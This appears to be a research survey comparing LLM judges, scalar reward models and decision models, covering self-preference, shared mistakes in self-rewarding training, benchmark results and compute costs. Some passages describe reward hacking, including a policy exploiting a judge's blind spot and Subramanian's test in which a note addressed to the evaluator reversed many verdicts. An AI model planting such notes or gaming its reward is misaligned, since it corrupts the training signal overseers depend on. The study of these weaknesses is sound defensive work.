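Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would agree on the correct option with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.03, for a total of 0.52. Choosing different wrong options counts as disagreeing. If the models actually agree with probability 0.64, their similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

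Nine judges then decided whether 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. More similar models also tended to be more accurate, but the link between similarity and marks remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

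Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If this trend has continued, a judge from another company may be less independent now than it was a few years ago.

### What training does to a shared mistake

A judge's usefulness depends heavily on how often it approves wrong answers. Suppose 70% of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge approves 95% of those. If it also approves 90% of the wrong answers, it approves 66.5% + 27% = 93.5% of all answers, and 71% of the approved answers are correct, barely more than the original 70%. If it approves only 40% of the wrong answers, 85% of the approved answers are correct. A test using only correct answers would not distinguish these two judges, because both approve 95% of them.

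Whether the second judge is useful over many rounds of training depends on which wrong answers make up the 40%. Suppose it approves every answer that contains one particular mistake, which appears in 12% of all answers, and rejects every other wrong answer. Suppose also that the judge stays the same and that each round makes the policy reproduce exactly the mix of answers the judge approved.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers with the shared mistake | Other wrong answers | Approved by the judge |
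|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 12.0% | 18.0% | 78.5% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 0% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 0% | 96.1% |
| 20 | 67.6% | 32.4% | 0% | 96.6% |
| 50 | 31.0% | 69.0% | 0% | 98.5% |

The first round improves the policy a lot because it removes the mistakes the judge can detect. After that, the judge approves 95% of correct answers and 100% of answers with the shared mistake, so each round makes the mistake slightly more common. By round 18, the policy is worse than it was at the start. The judge's approval rate rises throughout, so the reward alone would suggest steady progress.

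Real training doesn't copy approved answers so exactly, and other factors, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, can slow the decline. But the example shows that an early gain from self-made rewards is weak evidence that longer training will help, and that a collapse can happen even if the judge doesn't get worse.

Replacing the judge's verdict with a vote among the policy's own answers creates a similar risk. Suppose a policy answers a problem ten times, giving the wrong answer, 12, six times and the correct answer, 15, four times. A reward for agreeing with the majority makes 12 more likely. The policy can get the highest possible reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

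Two of the experiments described earlier show actual declines, one from ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 2 in the CREAM project and the other from training with a fixed, separate judge in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Declines can therefore also occur when a model doesn't judge itself. Neither experiment shows how much of the decline came from mistakes the policy and judge shared.

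### Outside labels and frozen copies

Outside labels address shared mistakes most directly, because they don't depend on what the model has learned. In the invented example, suppose someone checks a random tenth of the approved answers against known solutions and removes the wrong ones. Only 90% of answers with the shared mistake then survive, down from 100%, while 95% of correct answers do, so the mistake becomes less common each round. After ten rounds, 91% of the answers are correct, compared with 78% without the checks. A modest number of checks can therefore be enough, provided they cover the kind of question the model gets wrong.

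The earlier experiments support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-GRM improved far more with a reference answer than with extra votes of its own, and URPO's model was a poor judge without outside preference labels.

A frozen earlier copy of the policy is a much weaker remedy. Freezing stops the judge from drifting as the meta-judge did in meta-rewarding, but the copy still has the mistakes the policy started with. In the invented example, the shared mistake spread even though the judge never changed. A frozen judge also can't learn to recognise new tricks, which is why Hong and colleagues' separate reward model failed. None of the studies of self-preference or shared mistakes described here compared a frozen copy with a judge that keeps changing.

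Having the judge reason before its verdict takes more computing time but needs no new labels. In Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues' experiment on MATH500, reasoning first reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a correct one from 56.9% to 19.3%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell only from 71.0% to 56.2%. The benefit was also smaller for factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. Llama 3.1 8B's rate on MMLU fell from 48.1% to 41.2%.

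When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the effect of reasoning on self-preference became inconsistent, and the Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning. The results are compatible, because reasoning can help a judge reject wrong answers in general without reducing its extra preference for its own. Rejecting more wrong answers would still be valuable for self-rewarding.

### Other judges

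A judge from another model family has different training and probably makes some different mistakes. Encouragingly, GPT-4o and Claude each judged the other's answers on JudgeBench 8 to 9 points more accurately than the model that wrote them did. Goel and colleagues also found, in an experiment with 12 pairs of models, that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels gained more when the two models were less similar.

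Models from different developers can still make the same mistakes, however. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour similar models even outside their own family, so a developer would do better to measure how much the models' errors overlap before choosing a judge. A judge from the same family may be a particularly poor choice, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own family even when they grade with rubrics. In the paper's own experiment, judges assess answers from several families but never answers they wrote themselves. The experiment also records how predictable each judge finds each answer, to see how much of any family preference is due to familiarity.

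A panel of several judges can help if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three judges each approve 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote approves 35% of wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that are correct rises only from 85% to 87%. Requiring all three to agree raises that share to 97%, but the panel then rejects 14% of correct answers. If each judge instead approves 90% of wrong answers, a majority vote approves 97% of them, which is worse than using one judge. If all three judges approve the same wrong answers, a panel is no better at rejecting them than one judge.

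Tests of panels have had mixed results. ChatEval, in which several models debate before giving a verdict, scored only 34.0% on JudgeBench. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on answers that are very familiar to it, but they did not test this.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that panels of judges improved the consistency of verdicts by up to 15%. Part of their test resembles self-rewarding, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers to each question. On these closely matched answers, even the best judges tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Having a judge write its own rubric first led to 16.1% fewer verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. These gains are in consistency, not accuracy, so they would reduce random errors in a reward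 but could leave a shared mistake uncorrected.

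## Single-purpose reward models compared with all-in-one judges

Developers who don't want a policy to grade itself can train a separate model that only scores answers. The most specialised kind, a scalar reward model, outputs only a number, so it can't make formatting errors. Developers can also choose its size and retrain it without changing the policy. But it doesn't explain its scores, and users can't ask it to apply a new criterion. The specialist models that struggled with JudgerBench's formats were similarly inflexible. This inflexibility matters a good deal on a testing platform, but less in reinforcement learning, where the reward model usually gets the same kind of input thousands of times.

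### RewardBench 2

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused requests from real users, while the first version took its prompts from existing tests. Leading models score about 20 points lower on the new version.

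Three of the six sections cover factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Another covers precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". In the Focus section, the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered request. The Ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the difference between any two right answers. A model that scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "pink" 1.0 passes, because the gap of 1.6 between "green" and "pink" is larger than the gap of 0.4 between "red" and "green".

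Malik and colleagues tested general chat models with two prompts and reported the better result. One prompt had the model pick the best from all the answers shown together, and the other had it grade each answer separately from 1 to 10. When grading separately, the models often gave several answers the same grade.

| Judge | Type | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
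|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit 72B | Generative, trained with rubrics | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General chat model | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | General chat model | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Malik and colleagues' 70B model | Scalar | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

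The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points. Without the Focus section, its lead shrinks to 2.0 points. The Focus result may be partly due to familiar data. When Malik and colleagues trained a reward model on SkyworkAI's older preference data instead of their own, its Focus score rose from 71.3 to 93.7. Gemini was much better at mathematics, where a judge can work out the answer before choosing.

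Single-purpose reward models also seem to benefit from ordinary chat training. Malik and colleagues trained scalar reward models, which can't chat, on the same preference data from different starting points. Starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 64.9, and starting from Meta's chat version gave 72.8. With Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 68.2 and 73.3.

### Choosing an answer and training a policy

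A reward model can improve answers without training the policy by choosing the best of several samples. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from the same chat model, an early version of Tülu 3 8B that had only supervised fine-tuning. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose across seven ordinary tests.

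The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with PPO using each of 17 reward models in turn, and averaged its results over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. The table shows five of the runs, and the last two columns use different sets of tests.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Choosing among 16 answers | After PPO |
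|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Nine reward models started from a Tülu model and were trained on data that included Tülu's own prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a modest level, greater accuracy had no visible benefit. A very bad reward model still did harm, as one trained on reversed preferences scored 6.1 and lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

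The reward models built from Meta's chat version were the best at choosing answers, but they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage. Tülu and Meta's chat model come from the same pretrained Llama, so any mismatch must lie in their later training. The gap remained when the team weakened PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy. But only three reward models came from Meta's version, and the experiment doesn't show what about them caused the problem.

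The judge and the policy share a lineage when the policy judges itself, but also when a separate reward model starts as a copy of the policy, as with those built from the supervised Tülu model. The result is therefore a reason not to simply download the reward model with the highest score, but it doesn't favour shared weights in particular. A judge from a different lineage can still give a useful reward. NVIDIA, for example, trains its Nemotron models with a judge built from Qwen3.

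A reward model with separate weights from the policy can still prefer answers from its own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight chat models to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Tülu, Llama or Qwen ranked their own family's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. A specialist made from a copy of the policy may therefore share some of the policy's preferences.

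### A small scalar model with a great deal of data

The leading scalar model on RewardBench 2 comes from SkyworkAI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight scalar models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They focused on the preference data, starting with 40 million public pairs and keeping 26 million.

People first checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. After each round, the team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs. They selected the rest automatically, based on agreement among the original labels, the reward models and the language models.

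The human checks mattered most. In a test of the first round, adding human-checked pairs raised the average score by 2.3 points, while adding pairs that only language models had checked raised it by 0.1. When the language models were given human-checked examples, their labels raised the score by 0.9 points more than their unaided labels did.

On seven judging tests, the 8-billion-parameter model built from Llama averaged 85.8, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter version averaged 75.2, although it was 8 points behind the 70B model on RewardBench 2. The 8B model also outscored CompassJudger-2 32B, an all-in-one judge four times its size, by 96.4 to 92.6 on RewardBench and 86.4 to 73.0 on RMB. That comparison is weak evidence about which design is better, because SkyworkAI had far more preference data and each team tested its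 own model.

On JudgeBench, the 8B scalar model averaged 80.0 across the four subjects, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest setting, averaged 86.2. The scalar model did better on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%), but o3-mini judged all 42 pairs of programs correctly, compared with 78.6% for the scalar model. The scalar model reads each answer only once, which may be enough to recognise a false fact but not to follow a program through its steps.

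SkyworkAI's single-purpose reward model also depended on general chat models, which did much of the labelling. They did this once, before reward model training, so it adds no compute to policy training.

### Decision models

A newer kind of specialist model takes an answer and a question about it, and outputs probabilities for the possible replies. These decision models don't generate text, so they are nearly as fast as scalar models, but users can still change the question. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) compared 14 of them with four generative judges based on general chat models. Those with published sizes range from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Each judge evaluated every JudgeBench pair in both orders.

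| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2, without Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chat model, with reasoning | 94.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5.6 | Chat model, with reasoning | 93.1 | 87.8 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | Chat model, without reasoning | 84.4 | 82.7 |
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 83.7 | 87.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Chat model, without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.2 |

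The best decision models roughly matched GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. With reasoning on, the chat models scored about 9 to 10 points higher than the decision models on JudgeBench, but on RewardBench 2 the difference was within the margin of error for a sample of 300 prompts. Subramanian left out several decision models that rank higher on general leaderboards, so the ones tested may not be the best available.

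The RewardBench 2 scores aren't directly comparable with Malik and colleagues' averages. Subramanian's full set has 1,763 prompts, the number *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) gives for the test without Ties, and larger sections seem to count for more. Without Ties, and with the other sections weighted by size, Skywork-Reward-V2 8B was right on about 89% of prompts. A small scalar model from 2025 therefore does about as well on this test as the leading chat models of late 2026. The chat models lead clearly on JudgeBench because its questions more often require working out the right answer.

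Subramanian also compared Kev-4B, a decision model built from the pretrained Qwen3.5-4B, with a generative judge of the same size, the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B. On JudgeBench, Kev scored 68.3% when it answered a checklist of questions about each response, and Qwen scored 65.6% without reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen reached 84.0%, but a typical judgement took 117 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for Kev. Subramanian concludes that the lack of reasoning is the main limit on small decision models. The two models had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the decision format.

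Giving the decision models a reference answer made up for much of their missing reasoning. GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer per question, and the models checked whether each response agreed with it. With these references, 11 of the 14 models scored 90.3% to 93.4% on JudgeBench. This works when a question has a definite answer, but on RewardBench 2, which has more open-ended requests, references lowered d1-ultra's score from 86.7% to 79.1%.

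Some decision models would be risky as rewards because they are easy to mislead. Subramanian added a note addressed to the evaluator to the wrong answer in each pair. The note reversed at most 4.7% of the correct verdicts of five decision models, but 16.7% to 49.0% for the other nine. A policy trained with reinforcement learning could discover such a trick by chance, and the reward would then reinforce it. Generative judges can be misled too. The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B run without reasoning.

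### The cost of scoring sixteen answers

Suppose a policy generates 16 answers of 500 tokens each to a short prompt, and each written judgement also takes 500 tokens. The answers form 120 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 240 judgements.

| Scoring method | Calls to the model | Answer tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 16 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Judge, all answers in one prompt | 1 | 8,000 | 500 |
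| Judge, one answer at a time | 16 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Judge, elimination tournament in both orders | 30 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 240 | 240,000 | 120,000 |

To judge every pair, the judge would write 15 times as many tokens as the answers contain, or 1.2 billion tokens over 10,000 prompts. Writing is also slower than reading, because a model can process existing text in parallel but has to produce new tokens in sequence.

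Sharing weights saves the memory that a second model would need. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reward model's weights take up 16 gigabytes. This saving stays the same however long training lasts, while the compute needed for written judgements grows with every prompt. If the shared judge compares all pairs of responses, running it will almost certainly cost more than hosting a scalar model of the same size.

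The trade-off changes if the judge scores all the answers in one prompt, as URPO does. This needs no second model and few generated tokens, though 500 tokens leave only about 30 for each answer. The order of the answers may also affect the scores, and correcting for this by judging them in several orders multiplies the computation.

Grading each answer separately avoids the effect of order but can be much less accurate than grading two together. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had people grade pairs of answers in 47 language varieties for qualities such as fluency and tone. Language models then graded the same answers, either separately or two at a time. GPT-4.1's grades agreed with the human grades on which answer was better, or that the two were equal, for 41.7% of pairs when graded separately and 59.2% when graded together. The other seven models also did better when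 grading two answers together. Prompts with more than two answers might keep some of this advantage, but Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test them.

Giving a decision model a reference answer is another cheap option. In Subramanian's test, the judges had to find a correct solution among 16. The decision model Jev, given a reference answer written by GPT-5.6, found one 90.8% of the time, and GPT-5.6 with reasoning found one 91.2% of the time. The reference answer and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent per prompt, compared with 8.3 cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

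### Learning from critiques without writing them

A scalar model can also learn from written critiques during training and skip the writing when it scores. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, did this for image editing. Their model reads an instruction, the original image and the edited one. It has one output layer for the score and another for text, and both use the same underlying network. The loss combines the two tasks:

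$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.7.$$

The first term trains the model to score the preferred edit higher, and the second trains it to reproduce a critique written by GPT-5. When the model serves as a reward, only the score layer runs. Yang and colleagues varied the text while keeping the images, preference labels and reward-model architecture the same. The first two result columns show accuracy on judging tests, and the last shows how much an image editor improved on GEdit-Bench, an image-editing test, after reinforcement learning.

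| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Editor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% | 0.82 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% | 0.89 |
| Critiques of other images | 68.3% | 59.2% | 0.49 |
| Matching critiques | 85.1% | 69.3% | 1.00 |

Training on neutral captions gave about half of the improvement in accuracy, so part of the benefit came from learning to describe images. Matching critiques improved accuracy further and mismatched ones reduced it, so extra text alone can't explain the gain. Some of the gain may still come from GPT-5's knowledge, because the version trained without text learned only from preference labels.

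These results weaken the argument that all-in-one judges are better because writing critiques teaches a model to judge. A scalar reward model can get the same benefit without writing anything during policy training. Yang and colleagues' model could also still write usable text. When they asked it to describe the faults in an edit and gave the description to the editing model, that model's average score on GEdit-Bench rose from 6.42 to 6.78. They didn't test whether the reward model could still handle ordinary requests, so it isn't known to be an all-in-one judge.

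### What a fair comparison would need

Developers could compare the designs directly by training a scalar reward model, a single-purpose judge and an all-in-one judge from the same chat model, with the same preference labels. If the judges also learn from critiques, the scalar model should too, through a second loss like the one in Joint Reward Modeling. A fourth version, trained only on the ordinary examples from the all-in-one mixture, would show how much those examples contribute by themselves.

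The versions should also have equal compute budgets for training and scoring. A scalar model uses much less compute to score an answer, so a fair test might let it be larger or score more answers.

Each version would then need to be tested for accuracy on new answer pairs, with enough prompts and training runs to distinguish small differences from chance. The judges would also need tests of whether they can follow evaluation formats absent from training and whether they have become better or worse at ordinary tasks than the untouched chat model. Finally, identical policies would need to be trained on each version's scores for long enough for reward hacking to appear. Malik and colleagues' PPO results show why judging accuracy can't replace this last test.

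Final policies should be evaluated by people or against fixed answers, because another judge may share the reward model's weaknesses. An experiment by Whitehouse and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They trained Qwen3-4B as a judge with GRPO, which raised its agreement with human preferences from 57.1% to 60.0%. They then used the judge to reward a separate copy of Qwen3-4B. This copy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward was its average grade across all its comparisons.

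| Evaluator, ten languages | Before training | After training | Trained model preferred | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, trained as a judge | 3.36 | 4.22 | 69.7% | 9.6% |
| People | 3.31 | 3.67 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

Human raters agreed that the policy had improved, but their ratings showed less than half the gain that the Llama judge's ratings did. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges rewarded a caricature of native style. They did not compare their judge with a scalar reward model or an untrained judge, so the experiment shows that it was useful but not that it was better than an alternative that needs less compute.

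The next table shows which of the four tests the main projects ran. It includes the CompassJudger-2 team's tests of RISE-Judge. The test of new formats doesn't apply to scalar models.

| Project | Judging accuracy | New formats | Ordinary tasks | Policy trained on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four early judges | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CompassJudger-1 | Yes | Yes | Only between its own versions | No |
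| RISE-Judge | Yes | One added instruction | Against Qwen's chat model, not its own starting model | Yes |
| CompassJudger-2 | Yes | One added instruction | Yes | No |
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Yes | No | Against a version without judging data | Yes, itself |
| URPO | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, itself |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | Yes | No | Yes | No, only choosing among answers |
| DeepSeek-V4 | No | No | Finished model only | Yes, without a comparison |
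| RewardBench 2's scalar models | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| Decision models | Yes | Several kinds of question | No | No, only choosing among answers |
| Joint Reward Modeling | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MENLO | Yes | No | No | Yes |

None of these projects compared a scalar reward model, a single-purpose judge and an all-in-one judge using the same starting model, labels and computing budget. URPO came closest, because it trained policies with a shared judge and with separate reward models, but those reward models were trained only on preference data.
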